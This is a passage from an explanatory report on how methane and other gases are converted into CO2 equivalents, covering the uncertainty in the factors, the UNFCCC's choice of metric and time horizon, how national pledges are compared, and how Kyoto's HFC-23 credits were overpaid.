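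The remaining difference comes mainly from the carbon cycle. A warmer climate weakens the uptake of carbon by land and ocean, so any gas that warms the planet also leaves some extra carbon dioxide in the air. In 2013 the IPCC's standard values counted this response for carbon dioxide but not for other gases, which understated methane's relative effect. When Myhre and colleagues included the response for the other gases too, methane's factor rose from 28 to 34 over 100 years and from 84 to 86 over 20 years. Nitrous oxide's 100-year factor rose from 265 to 298. They thought the consistent treatment was likely to be better, although the uncertainty in the response was about as large as the response. Both sets of values are still cited, so a reader may find 28 and 34 attributed to the same assessment. The IPCC has included the response by default since 2021, and its effect on methane's factor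 is now much smaller.

### How uncertain the factors are

For the Fifth Assessment Report, the IPCC estimated the uncertainty in methane's 100-year AGWP at 29 per cent and in that of carbon dioxide at 26 per cent. These are ranges that should contain the true value with 90 per cent probability. Since the factor divides one by the other, the two combine in the same way as the errors in an inventory:

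√(29² + 26²) ≈ 39 per cent

Myhre and colleagues round this to 40 per cent, so the factor of 28 could be anywhere from about 17 to 39. Over 20 years the uncertainty is 30 per cent, which gives a range of about 59 to 109.

Ozone is one of the largest sources of uncertainty in methane's global warming potential. The IPCC's best estimate is that ozone adds 50 per cent to methane's direct effect, with a range of 20 to 80 per cent. With everything else unchanged, methane's 100-year factor is 23 at the low end of that range and 34 at the high end.

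More research has not narrowed these ranges. In 2007 the IPCC gave a range of 35 per cent for its direct GWPs, which leave out indirect effects. Gillenwater lists 2021 ranges of 40 per cent for methane over 100 years and 32 per cent over 20. The 100-year range for nitrous oxide widened from 29 to 47 per cent between the last two assessments. The range around 28 contains all five of methane's 100-year values since 1995, as well as the 34, so a change in the factor from 25 to 28 does not show that scientists discovered a large mistake.

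An error in the factor does not cancel in a world total, whereas independent errors in inventories partly do. If the true factor for methane is 20 rather than 28, every country's methane figure in CO2e is too high by the same proportion. A comparison of two countries that emit only methane would still be correct. But a country with many cattle would look worse than it should beside one that burns coal, and counting cows or coal more accurately would not correct that.

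### Fossil and non-fossil methane

When methane breaks down, most of its carbon becomes carbon dioxide. A cow's methane contains carbon that grass recently took from the air, so this carbon is only returning there. Methane from a gas well or coal mine contains carbon that had been underground for millions of years, so the carbon dioxide it forms adds carbon to the air.

A tonne of methane contains enough carbon to make 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the extra warming is small compared with that of the methane itself. Some of it also falls outside the horizon because the carbon dioxide forms gradually. In 2013 the IPCC set the 100-year factor at 30 for fossil methane and 28 for other methane. Part of that gap comes from rounding, as the AGWPs in the IPCC's table give 29.8 and 28.5, a difference of 1.3. In the 2021 figures the gap is 2.8.

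Officials who want to use the higher fossil factor for methane must first check how they calculated their carbon dioxide emissions. Many inventories count all the carbon in the fuel a country uses as if it became carbon dioxide. That figure already includes the carbon in any methane that escapes unburnt, so the fossil factor would count it twice. The IPCC left this carbon out of its methane factor in 2007 for that reason. Gillenwater's guide uses the fossil factor for leaks and industrial processes, and the lower factor for biological sources and methane from incomplete combustion.

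For the lower value in 2021, he gives 27.9 over 100 years and 81.2 over 20, from a supplement to the Sixth Assessment Report. The report's main chapter gives 27 and about 80 for non-fossil methane. For a country that emits 1.5 million tonnes of methane, using 27.9 instead of 27 adds 1.35 million tonnes of CO2e to its total. That is more than some small island states emit in a year, but far less than the effect of changing the time horizon.

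### The effect on a national total

Suppose a country emits 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1.5 million tonnes of methane in a year, and nothing else:

| Methane factor | Methane (million tonnes of CO2e) | National total (million tonnes of CO2e) | Methane's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (Fourth Assessment Report, 100 years) | 37.5 | 77.5 | 48% |
| 28 (Fifth Assessment Report, 100 years) | 42 | 82 | 51% |
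| 84 (Fifth Assessment Report, 20 years) | 126 | 166 | 76% |

The emissions are the same in every row. The total rises by 6 per cent when the country adopts the newer report and doubles when it also shortens the time horizon. The uncertainty in the factor of 28 alone would allow a total from 65 to 99 million tonnes.

A neighbour that emits 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and no methane is the larger emitter in the first row and the smaller one in the second. The choice of factor also affects where a government would look for cuts. With a factor of 25, the country would have to cut 400,000 tonnes of methane to lower its total by 10 million tonnes. With a factor of 84, it would have to cut only 119,000 tonnes. With either factor, it would have to cut 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to get the same reduction.

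Percentage pledges are less sensitive to the factor, as long as the government applies the same one to both years. Suppose the country promised a 10 per cent cut when the factor was 25, and met the pledge by burning less coal, which cut its carbon dioxide by 7.75 million tonnes and left its methane unchanged. With a factor of 28 for both years, the total falls from 82 to 74.25 million tonnes, a cut of 9.5 per cent, and the country narrowly misses its target. Gillenwater compares such revisions to moving the goal after the player has kicked the ball, and the climate treaties prescribe one set of values at a time partly to avoid this. The error is larger if officials forget to recalculate the base year, because they would then compare 74.25 million tonnes with the old figure of 77.5 and record less than half of the cut.

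If the country had instead met its promise by cutting methane by 310,000 tonnes, the revision would have helped it, because the same cut would count as 10.6 per cent with a factor of 28 and 15.7 per cent with a factor of 84.

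## Choosing the metric and the time horizon

The formula for a global warming potential does not specify a time horizon. In a series of decisions that began in 1995, governments chose 100 years and chose to compare gases by forcing rather than by temperature or damage.

### The precedent of ozone depletion

The IPCC proposed the global warming potential in 1990, borrowing the idea of a common unit from the Montreal Protocol of 1987. That treaty limits gases that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Some of these gases do more damage than others, so each government multiplies its tonnage of each gas by the gas's ozone-depletion potential (ODP), which is the amount of ozone a kilogram of the gas destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11.

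The standard ODP has no time horizon. Every CFC eventually breaks down, so scientists can add up the ozone loss over all time. They can't do the same for carbon dioxide, because in the IPCC's decay formula about a fifth of each pulse never leaves the air. As the horizon lengthens, the pulse's total forcing grows without limit and every other gas's factor shrinks towards zero, so someone has to choose a finite horizon.

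The IPCC's *Radiative Forcing of Climate*, a chapter of its 1990 report, gives factors for 20, 100 and 500 years. It also estimates that people emitted 26,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 300 million tonnes of methane in 1990. The horizon determines how large the methane looks beside the carbon dioxide:

| Horizon | Methane factor in 1990 | Methane emissions (million tonnes of CO2e) | Relative to carbon dioxide emissions |
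|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 63 | 18,900 | 73% |
| 100 years | 21 | 6,300 | 24% |
| 500 years | 9 | 2,700 | 10% |

The chapter presented the three horizons as "candidates for discussion" with no special significance. It suggested that a century or more might suit sea-level rise, which continues long after the emission, and that a few decades might suit near-term effects, since continents warm quickly. It described the figures as preliminary and said that no method was universally accepted and that perhaps no single one would meet every need of policy makers. It also said that carbon dioxide might not be the ideal gas to measure the others against, because its lifetime was so hard to specify.

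Governments nevertheless settled on a 100-year horizon. Sarofim and Giordano (2018), in *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, suggest that this was partly because 100 was the middle value. They found few attempts to justify the choice. One early assessment called the 100-year values a balanced representation of the different horizons, while the IPCC's 2013 report found no scientific argument for choosing 100 years over other horizons.

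### From an option to a rule

The parties to the UNFCCC first took up the question in Berlin in April 1995. Decision 4/CP.1 allowed countries to use global warming potentials in their reports (UNFCCC, 1995). Those that did should use the 100-year values, but they could add another time horizon. The decision gives no reason for preferring 100 years. In 1996 the parties decided that whenever industrialised countries used global warming potentials, they should use a 100-year horizon.

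In Kyoto in December 1997, governments were about to accept binding limits on the total of several gases, so the unit could no longer be optional. The draft of decision 2/CP.3 in UNFCCC (1997) reaffirms the 100-year values from the IPCC's Second Assessment Report and allows other horizons "for information purposes only". The Kyoto Protocol provides for regular reviews of the values, but a revision applies only to commitments adopted afterwards. Countries therefore counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide until the first set of limits expired in 2012, although the IPCC had raised the value twice by then.

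In 2011 the convention's scientific advisory body, SBSTA, acknowledged that global warming potentials were not designed for a particular policy goal, and that other metrics might suit some goals better. According to the UNFCCC overview, the parties asked it that year to assess the alternatives and recommend a metric for any third round of Kyoto limits. In 2016 SBSTA postponed this work until governments took up a third round, which they never did.

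The Paris Agreement reopened the choice of metric for a few years. In 2015 the parties asked only for accounting in line with "common metrics assessed by the IPCC", and the IPCC had assessed several. They settled the choice in 2018 with decision 18/CMA.1, which contains the agreement's reporting rules. Paragraph 37 of its annex requires countries to report their totals using the 100-year values from the Fifth Assessment Report, or from a later report if the parties agree on one. A 2021 decision excluded the separate value for fossil methane, so countries apply the factor of 28 to methane from leaking gas wells as well as from cattle.

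In 2022, at COP27 in Egypt, the parties extended these values to all reporting under the convention. UNFCCC's *Common metrics used to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence* gave countries until 31 December 2024 to adopt them. A government may also publish supplementary totals in another metric, such as GTP, if it names the factors and the IPCC report they came from. By 2028, when they review the rest of the reporting rules, the parties must consider whether to update the values. SBSTA plans to return to the subject at its 66th session in 2027, according to UNFCCC's *Common metrics to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence of greenhouse gases* (2022).

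COP31 in November 2026 appears to have left the metric and time horizon unchanged. The two methodological items on the agenda in UNFCCC's *SBSTA 65* (2026) concern a data interface and fuel for international transport, not metrics. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) lists the conference's main agreements and failures without mentioning metrics. Mail & Guardian reports that the abandoned political statement would have called for faster action on methane, but that is a separate issue from how to count it. The next conference opens in Addis Ababa on 8 November 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

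### What each metric does to a country's total

Suppose a negotiator represents the same country as before, with yearly emissions of 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1.5 million tonnes of methane. The factors below come from the Fifth Assessment Report. GTP100 is the 100-year global temperature-change potential, which compares how much two gases change the temperature a century after release.

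| Metric | Methane factor | National total (million tonnes of CO2e) | Credit for a 10% cut in methane (million tonnes of CO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP20 | 84 | 166 | 12.6 |
| GWP100 | 28 | 82 | 4.2 |
| GTP100 | 4 | 46 | 0.6 |

A low factor for methane could help or hurt the country. It makes the country's emissions look small, which helps if other governments judge countries by their totals. But it also makes methane cuts count for almost nothing towards a pledge, so the government would have to make almost all its reductions in power stations, vehicles and factories. A country with cheap ways to stop methane leaks might do better with a high factor, even though its total would double.

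### Twenty years or a hundred

People who favour a 20-year horizon usually do so because they think action is urgent. Methane does most of its warming in the first two decades, so comparing it with carbon dioxide over a full century can make fast action look unrewarding. Some also worry about tipping points, thresholds beyond which an ice sheet or a forest might change irreversibly. If the danger lies in the next few decades, they want the unit to reflect that. Not all of them want to replace GWP100. Sarofim and Giordano mention a proposal to publish the 20-year and 100-year values side by side.

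The drawback of a 20-year horizon is that a government with a fixed total could cut methane by 1 million tonnes and let carbon dioxide rise by 84 million tonnes. GWP100 would allow a rise of only 28 million. Much of the extra carbon dioxide would still be in the air long after the methane would have gone. Climate Analytics, a climate policy institute, makes this objection in its briefing *Greenhouse gas accounting metrics under the Paris Agreement*. It adds that a 500-year horizon has the opposite fault because it allows faster near-term warming, and it regards 100 years as a balance between the two.

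Sarofim and Giordano tried to make that balance more precise by finding the discount rate each horizon implies. A discount rate is the percentage by which a harm counts for less with each year of delay. They simulated pulses of methane and carbon dioxide and calculated the warming from each until 2500. They assumed that damage grows with the square of the temperature rise and in proportion to the size of the economy. After discounting the damage, they divided methane's total by that of an equal mass of carbon dioxide, then looked for the horizon at which the global warming potential gives the same ratio.

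A horizon of 100 years matched a discount rate of 3.3 per cent, and 20 years matched 12.6 per cent. When the researchers varied their assumptions about growth, damage and the climate, the middle half of the results ran from 2.7 to 4.1 per cent for the longer horizon and from 11.1 to 14.6 per cent for the shorter one. The difference is enormous over a lifetime. At 3.3 per cent, damage of $100 in fifty years' time counts as about $20 today:

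100 ÷ 1.033⁵⁰ ≈ 20

At a discount rate of 12.6 per cent, it counts as 26 cents. Few governments would defend such a high rate for climate policy, while rates around 3 per cent are common.

This is a useful objection to GWP20 but a weaker defence of GWP100. An earlier study that Sarofim and Giordano cite used an older emissions scenario and matched 100 years to a discount rate of only 1.75 per cent, so the match depends on forecasts of growth and emissions. The discount rate is also an ethical choice. Someone who thinks harm to later generations should count almost as much as harm today would use a lower rate, which implies a horizon longer than 100 years and a smaller factor for methane. The damage curve in the study is smooth and has no tipping points, so it doesn't address the argument that tipping points justify a 20-year horizon.

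The choice may affect cost less than fairness. Sarofim and Giordano describe a modelling study in which the world meets a limit on radiative forcing in 2100 using each of the three original horizons. The costs with GWP20 and GWP100 were within 4 per cent of each other, while GWP500 cost 18 per cent more. The study ended in 2100, so its results included little of the later benefit of cutting carbon dioxide, and this favours the shorter horizons.

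Costs change so little because methane cuts tend to be either cheap or expensive. Suppose emitters pay $50 per tonne of CO2e. Avoiding a tonne of methane then saves them $1,400 with a factor of 28, or $4,200 with a factor of 84. An operator who can seal a leak for $500 per tonne of methane will do it with either factor, while a farmer whose cuts would cost $8,000 per tonne won't make them with either. The choice of factor only affects cuts that cost between $1,400 and $4,200 per tonne, and the models contain few of those. However, the models may leave out practical obstacles and who pays. The larger factor triples the farmer's bill for the herd's methane even if the farmer changes nothing.

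### Temperature in a single year

The climate treaties aim to limit temperature, so it seems natural to compare gases by their effect on temperature. GTP compares that effect in one chosen year. In Sarofim and Giordano's simulation, the warming from a methane pulse peaks after 10 years and falls to 4 per cent of that peak after a century. The warming from a carbon dioxide pulse peaks after 18 years, and 51 per cent of that peak remains after a century. GTP100 compares only the warming that remains after a century, so its factor for methane is about 4, compared with 28 for GWP100.

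Brazil, which has one of the world's largest cattle herds, used GTP100 in the pledge it submitted before the 2015 Paris conference. Governments that favoured GTP100 argued that temperature is physically more relevant than forcing. Temperature is closer to the harm, but GTP100 also plays down short-lived gases, as Sarofim and Giordano point out. Cattle emit methane, which is short-lived, so a cattle country's total falls sharply when temperature is measured a hundred years out.

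The physical argument for using temperature does not favour measuring it in any particular year. Methane's GTP in the Fifth Assessment Report is 67 when measured after 20 years instead of 100, not far below its GWP20. GTP also excludes everything that happens before the chosen year. If a methane pulse worsened heatwaves for three decades and then faded, GTP100 would include almost none of that effect. Calculating GTP requires a further step, converting forcing to temperature, which adds uncertainty about how strongly and how quickly the climate responds.

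A government might instead fix the calendar year, say 2100, and measure every emission by its effect on that year's temperature. Methane's factor would then rise as the date approached, from about 14 with 50 years left to 67 with 20 left. Emitters would concentrate on cutting carbon dioxide at first and switch to cutting methane towards the end. That could be the best way to limit warming in 2100, but it would be a poor plan for the years after.

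### The cheapest path to a temperature goal

Economists have proposed using a model to calculate the factor. From the cost of cutting each gas, the model calculates the cheapest emissions path that keeps warming within a limit. Along that path, each gas has a price in each year, which reflects how much another tonne would add to the cost of staying within the limit. Methane's factor in a given year is its price divided by that of carbon dioxide. If countries used this factor, and the model were right, they would stay within the limit at the lowest total cost.

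*Cost-effective implementation of the Paris Agreement using flexible greenhouse gas metrics* examines such factors on different temperature paths, including some that temporarily overshoot the Paris limits. The factors change over time, mainly with the number of years left before temperatures stabilise, and overshoot strongly affects them. The researchers conclude that governments should stay free to change metrics as events unfold, if cost is a key consideration, and should not make GWP100 permanent.

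This dependence is awkward for negotiators. The UNFCCC draft of the abandoned COP31 statement expressed concern that peak warming would exceed 1.5°C and called for limits on the size and length of the overshoot. Calculating a cost-based factor would require assuming that size and length, and forecasting technology and prices for the rest of the century. Two competent teams would probably get different factors, and a small country's officials could not check either with simple arithmetic. The method also treats damage as zero below the temperature limit and infinite above it.

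Even with a perfect model, no single exchange rate between one-off emissions of methane and carbon dioxide would hold over time. Suppose temperatures have stabilised at an agreed level, and a country emits an extra pulse of carbon dioxide in return for a one-off cut in methane. The planet is slightly cooler at first, and then warmer than the agreed level for centuries. Sarofim and Giordano discuss two remedies. Countries could exchange a pulse of carbon dioxide for a lasting change in the rate of methane emissions, an idea that also underlies GWP*. Or they could set separate targets for the two gases, but then they could no longer replace a cut in one gas with a cheaper cut in the other.

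### Whether the Paris goals assume GWP100

Climate Analytics argues that governments can't change the metric now without changing what they agreed in Paris. Article 4 of the Paris Agreement calls for a balance between greenhouse gas emissions and removals in the second half of this century. The institute says this balance, measured in GWP100, is fully consistent with the agreement's temperature goal, and that other metrics can introduce fundamental inconsistencies.

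A goal of balancing different gases has no definite meaning until someone chooses the conversion factors. Suppose that in 2070 the world still emits 100 million tonnes of methane a year, mostly from farms, and has to balance it by removing carbon dioxide from the air. With a factor of 28, it would need to remove 2.8 billion tonnes a year. GTP100 would reduce this to 0.4 billion tonnes, and GWP20 would raise it to 8.4 billion. The UNFCCC overview says that metrics do not define goals, which is true of a temperature limit but not of a balance between gases.

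The legal evidence is weaker, because Article 4 does not name a metric and the parties made GWP100 compulsory for Paris reporting only three years later. It is still reasonable to think that the negotiators had GWP100 in mind, since every earlier decision on common reporting had used it. This supports interpreting the existing goal in terms of GWP100, but it does not show that GWP100 was the best choice, and the parties could still adopt another metric and restate the goal to match.

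### What physics can and cannot settle

Two delegates could accept every figure in the IPCC's reports and still disagree about the metric. Scientists can estimate, with some uncertainty, the forcing and temperature change that a tonne of each gas causes in each later year. Better research could change these estimates but not settle whether ten years of faster warming in the 2030s are worse than a slightly warmer twenty-third century, or whether to care about the peak, the total or the speed of warming.

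Other inputs, such as the cost of a feed additive in 2050 and the size of the world economy in 2100, are forecasts rather than physics or values, and people with the same values can disagree about them. The global damage potential, which compares the discounted harm from each gas, needs such forecasts as well as a discount rate and an estimate of how damage grows with temperature. Some researchers regard it as the best benchmark in principle. GWP is cruder because it measures forcing rather than damage and assumes constant concentrations of greenhouse gases, but its value judgement lies largely in one visible number, the time horizon.

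### The value of leaving the metric alone

Keeping the same unit can matter more for a pledge than using the best one available. A government plans power stations and farm policy years ahead, and a new conversion factor halfway through could make it miss its target. Other governments need the same factor to compare this year's report with an earlier one, or one country's with another's. They could recalculate the old figures after each revision, but would then have to decide whether to hold a country to its original promise or to the converted one.

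Negotiations would be difficult too. Every delegation can work out how a new metric would change its total, so a technical review could easily become an argument about who should cut more. The parties take such decisions by consensus. At COP31, objections from the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and some others were enough to stop the political statement. A proposal that doubled some countries' totals would give those countries an equally strong reason to object. Meanwhile, the parties would still need some unit for the reports due that year.

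A fixed convention can also preserve a mistake, but a mistake does less harm here because inventories list each gas separately. A government that wants to know how its methane will affect temperatures in 2040 can run a climate model with the tonnes listed in its inventory, without waiting for the other parties to change paragraph 37.

For 2028, the parties have committed only to consider whether the values need an update, which is a narrower task than choosing between metrics. If they replaced methane's value of 28 with the Sixth Assessment Report's 27 for non-fossil methane, the total for the negotiator's country would fall from 82 to 80.5 million tonnes, assuming all its methane came from farms and landfills. They would also have to decide again whether to give fossil methane its own factor, despite the risk of double counting.

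## Writing and comparing pledges in CO2e

Using GWP100, a government can convert any mix of gases into one total in CO2e. Readers can then compare 10 million tonnes in one inventory with 10 million in another, allowing for errors in the counting and the conversion factors. Pledges are harder to compare because they concern future amounts, which governments usually state relative to some other amount. Two governments can therefore promise the same percentage reduction in CO2e but commit to very different levels of emissions.

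### What a government has to disclose

In 2018 the parties to the Paris Agreement listed the information governments should supply with their second and later pledges. The three-page list, in UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21* (2018), includes the metric as one item among dozens. We Mean Business Coalition, which speaks for companies that plan investments around these pledges, says a target without a base year, a target year and a stated coverage is "effectively meaningless" for that purpose.

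The same emissions target can be expressed as different percentage cuts, depending on the base year. Suppose a country emitted 120 million tonnes of CO2e in 1990, 150 million in 2005 and 90 million in 2019, and intends to emit 60 million in 2035. It can announce a cut of 50 per cent from 1990, 60 per cent from 2005 or 33 per cent from 2019.

The government also has to say whether its target applies to one year or several. Two countries might each emit 100 million tonnes a year and promise to emit 50 million in the tenth year from now. The first lowers its annual emissions by 5 million tonnes each year and emits 725 million over the decade. The second makes no cuts for nine years, halves its emissions in the tenth and emits 950 million. Both keep their single-year pledge, although the second has emitted 225 million tonnes more.

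Pledges cover the gases unevenly. In the pledges that UNFCCC (2024) reviewed, every party included carbon dioxide, 91 per cent included methane and 89 per cent nitrous oxide, but only 54 per cent included hydrofluorocarbons. A country whose main source of emissions is cattle can leave out methane and promise a large percentage cut without reducing emissions from that source. Most parties in the review (81 per cent) had a target for all or almost all of the economy. The share was 89 per cent among the 64 newer pledges described in Down To Earth's *Global emissions curve is bending downward* (2025), though these came from a smaller group of countries.

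Land use causes more trouble, because a forest can absorb carbon in the base year, the target year or both. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes from everything except land, its forests absorb 20 million tonnes every year, and it promises a 50 per cent cut:

| Treatment of forests | Base-year figure (million tonnes) | Target (million tonnes) | Emissions allowed before removals (million tonnes) |
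|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of both years | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Counted in both years | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Counted only in the target year | 100 | 50 | 70 |

The effect is also visible in the world total. Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop* (2025) reports a UNFCCC projection of 48.9 billion tonnes of emissions in 2035 with land use and 49.4 billion without it. The first total is 12 per cent below its 2019 level and the second about 7 per cent. These figures imply that land was a net source of roughly 2.5 billion tonnes in 2019 and will be a small net sink by 2035. That change accounts for over 40 per cent of the projected fall in the total that includes land use.

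Some governments promise one cut unconditionally and a deeper one if they receive foreign finance. According to Mongabay India, the 113 parties with new pledges would emit 32.1 billion tonnes in 2035 on average, or 31.4 billion if they fully carried out the conditional parts. The 2018 list has no item for conditions, so readers have to look for them in the general description of the target.

The last item is traded credits. Under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, a country can pay for a reduction elsewhere and count it towards its own pledge. A country that promised to emit 50 million tonnes can emit 60 million if it buys 10 million tonnes of credits. The seller has to add those 10 million tonnes back in accounting for its own pledge, or both countries will claim the same cut. The 2018 decision prohibits this double counting, but governments are only asked to declare in advance that they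 intend to use Article 6, not how much they will use it.

### Three kinds of target

An absolute target limits emissions to a fixed amount, or to a percentage of a past year's emissions. A second kind promises a cut against projected emissions, often called business as usual, which is a forecast of what the country would emit without the new policies. The third, an intensity target, limits emissions per unit of gross domestic product (GDP). All three kinds are in use:

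| Country | Pledge | Emissions allowed in the target year |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 81% below 1990 by 2035 | 0.19 × emissions in 1990 |
| Liberia | 64% below business as usual by 2035 | 0.36 × emissions projected for 2035 |
| India | 45% less per unit of GDP by 2030, from 2005 | 0.55 × emissions in 2005 × (GDP in 2030 ÷ GDP in 2005) |

The British pledge is the easiest to convert into tonnes. The United Kingdom emitted roughly 770 million tonnes in 1990, and the pledge allows it to emit about 150 million in 2035, whatever happens to its economy. Only a revision of the 1990 figure or a different treatment of land use would change this limit much.

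Liberia's pledge appears in *NDC洞察系列*, the UN Development Programme's series on new NDCs. Whether the pledge would cut emissions below today's level depends on the forecast. Suppose a country that emits 100 million tonnes today made the same promise, to emit 64 per cent less in 2035 than forecast. With a forecast of 200 million tonnes, it could emit 72 million, 28 per cent less than today. With a forecast of 300 million, it could emit 108 million, more than today. A government that wants an easy target has a reason to forecast rapid growth, and nobody can check the forecast afterwards, because the policies will have changed the outcome. Liberia also plans to reduce its rate of deforestation by 10 per cent, so its baseline probably depends on how much forest it expected to lose.

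An intensity target depends on economic growth. If a country promises to cut its emissions per unit of GDP by 60 per cent over ten years, its emissions at the end, as a share of those at the start, are:

0.40 × 1.05¹⁰ = 0.65, if GDP grows by 5 per cent a year

0.40 × 1.03¹⁰ = 0.54, if GDP grows by 3 per cent a year

Its emissions fall by 35 per cent in the first case and 46 per cent in the second. With growth of about 9.6 per cent a year, they would not fall at all. PWOnlyIAS's *UNFCCC Synthesis Report*, a study guide for civil-service candidates, lists a pledge by India that runs for 25 years, which makes growth matter more. India's emissions would fall only if its GDP grew by less than 2.4 per cent a year. At 6 per cent, India could keep its pledge and emit 2.4 times as much in 2030 as in 2005.

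A country can have good reason to choose an intensity target. A poor country cannot predict its growth a decade ahead, and an absolute limit might force it to choose between meeting its pledge and building hospitals. The weakness of an absolute target is that the effort it requires depends on economic growth. To cut emissions by 35 per cent over ten years, a country has to lower its intensity by 60 per cent if GDP grows by 5 per cent a year, but only by 35 per cent if the economy stagnates. A country in a long recession can therefore meet an absolute target without any climate policy. Under the Paris Agreement, developed countries should adopt absolute targets for the whole economy, while developing countries are encouraged to move towards economy-wide targets over time.

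The choice between these forms greatly affects the world total. *Guidance on emissions metrics for nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement* (Denison, Forster and Smith, 2019) cites an estimate that the first round of pledges would lead to emissions of 52.0 to 59.3 billion tonnes of CO2e in 2030. Most of this 7.3-billion-tonne range comes from assumptions about economies and populations, particularly where countries have intensity targets. Different baselines and energy statistics add to it.

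Two pledges converted into tonnes for the same year can still differ in effort. One government may cut 10 million tonnes by closing a coal plant that was about to close anyway, and another by rebuilding its steel industry. CO2e measures neither the cost of a cut nor the wealth of the country that makes it. Under the 2018 list, each government judges this for itself and has to explain why it considers its pledge fair and ambitious.

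### Equal totals, different temperatures

Even if every country had an absolute target with full coverage, the mix of gases could still vary within the total. Denison and colleagues measured how much this would affect the climate, using 222 emission scenarios from the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. The IPCC sorts these scenarios into five classes, ranging from those that stay below 1.5°C throughout to those that are more likely than not to stay below 2°C.

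For each class, the researchers calculated the average CO2e emissions in every year. They then adjusted each scenario's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry until its total matched that average, without changing methane or nitrous oxide. For example, if one scenario has 300 million tonnes of methane in some year and another has 200 million, the second needs 2.8 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide for the totals to match, using a factor of 28. They also gave all scenarios in a class the same emissions of aerosols, fine particles that mostly cool the climate, so that differences in aerosols would not affect the result.

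They ran each adjusted scenario through FaIR, the simple climate model that Lynch and colleagues also used, with up to 1,000 combinations of settings. They kept only the combinations that reproduced the warming observed since 1880 and took the median temperature. The differences between scenarios therefore reflect the mix of gases rather than uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds.

With GWP100, the spread within a class was at most 0.17°C, which is also the IPCC's upper estimate. The spread is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, so a few scenarios lie outside it. The researchers repeated the exercise for 2100 with GWP20 and with GTP over 20, 50 and 100 years. GWP100 and the 20-year GTP produced the smallest spreads, which is a point in favour of the existing rule.

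Economic models produced the methane levels, which limits how far the scenarios can differ, but the adjustment to carbon dioxide was only arithmetic. The figure also describes the whole world's emissions over decades, so one country's choice of gases would change the temperature by much less.

Denison and colleagues consider the ambiguity real but less urgent than the weakness of the pledges. By the estimates they cite, warming would have exceeded the goal of staying well below 2°C by 0.4 to 1.1°C even if governments had fully implemented the pledges of that time. Still, the ambiguity will matter more as governments remove other sources of uncertainty.

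They propose that governments state the expected emissions of each gas beside the total, without making these figures binding. This requires no agreement on a new metric, and Japan's pledge already included such figures. Large emitters could start with carbon dioxide and methane, since five countries produce 45 per cent of the world's methane. Binding methane targets are a separate proposal. The parties can ask for these figures when they review the 2018 list, a process due to run from 2027 to 2028.

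### Kyoto's tradable units

The Kyoto Protocol used CO2e for more than adding up emissions. It turned each tonne into a unit that governments could buy and sell. An industrialised country received assigned amount units, each of which allowed it to emit one tonne of CO2e between 2008 and 2012. The number depended on its limit, which was typically 5 to 8 per cent below its 1990 emissions. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted a cut of 8 per cent received:

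100 million × 0.92 × 5 years = 460 million units

If it emitted 475 million tonnes over the five years, it had to obtain another 15 million units. It could buy them from a country with units to spare, or fund a project that reduced emissions abroad.

Trade of this kind lowers the cost of a given cut if the limits are below what countries would have emitted anyway, but the limits for Russia and Ukraine were above that level. Wara (2006), in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, explains that both countries could emit as much as in 1990, although their industries had collapsed with the Soviet Union and their emissions were already far lower. The generous limits helped to persuade enough countries to ratify the treaty for it to take effect, but they also created surplus units. If a country with 500 million units emits only 350 million tonnes because its factories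 have closed, it can sell 150 million units, and the buyers can emit 150 million tonnes more than their own limits allow. Every tonne is correctly measured in CO2e, but the seller has made no cuts to offset the buyers' extra emissions.

Developing countries had no emissions limits under the protocol, so they had no assigned amount units to sell. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let them earn credits from individual projects. An auditor compared a project's emissions with a baseline, an estimate of what the site would have emitted without the scheme, and the CDM issued one credit for each tonne of CO2e below that baseline. Governments and companies in rich countries could then use the credits to meet their limits. The CDM's planners mostly had clean power stations in mind.

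### The price of destroying HFC-23

Cheaper reductions were available at factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for Teflon. For every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, these factories also produce between 1.5 and 4 tonnes of HFC-23, an unwanted by-product. Before the CDM, plants in developing countries released it into the air. Under Kyoto's rules, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of CO2e, so burning a tonne earned 11,700 credits.

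Wara calculates what this meant for 1 kilogram of HCFC-22 from a plant with a by-product rate of 3 per cent, at the 2006 price of €9 per credit:

0.03 kg of HFC-23 × 11,700 = 351 kg of CO2e = 0.351 credits

0.351 × €9 ≈ €3.16

Capturing and burning the HFC-23 cost about €0.09. The kilogram of refrigerant sold for about €1.60, so the plant could earn nearly twice as much from destroying its waste as from selling its product. By these figures, the destruction cost around €0.25 per tonne of CO2e. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, put it at €0.17 (EIA, 2010). According to *Double standards on offsets in EU legislation* (2013), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, Europe spent €1.8 billion on HFC-23 credits from 2008 to 2010, about 70 times the €25.6 million that the destruction cost.

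HFC-23 is an extremely strong and long-lived gas, so its high conversion factor was not the mistake. The IPCC later raised the factor to 14,800, which would have made each kilogram destroyed even more profitable. The price of a credit followed the price of carbon dioxide permits in Europe, where cuts were expensive, and the factor applied that price to a gas that was almost free to destroy. Wara calls global warming potentials a "defacto currency exchange rate" for this reason. He accepts that buyers still paid less than they would have for cuts at home, but objects that they could have had the same reductions for far less. He estimates that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would have cost about $31 million a year, while the credits for two thirds of it would probably cost buyers between €250 million and €750 million.

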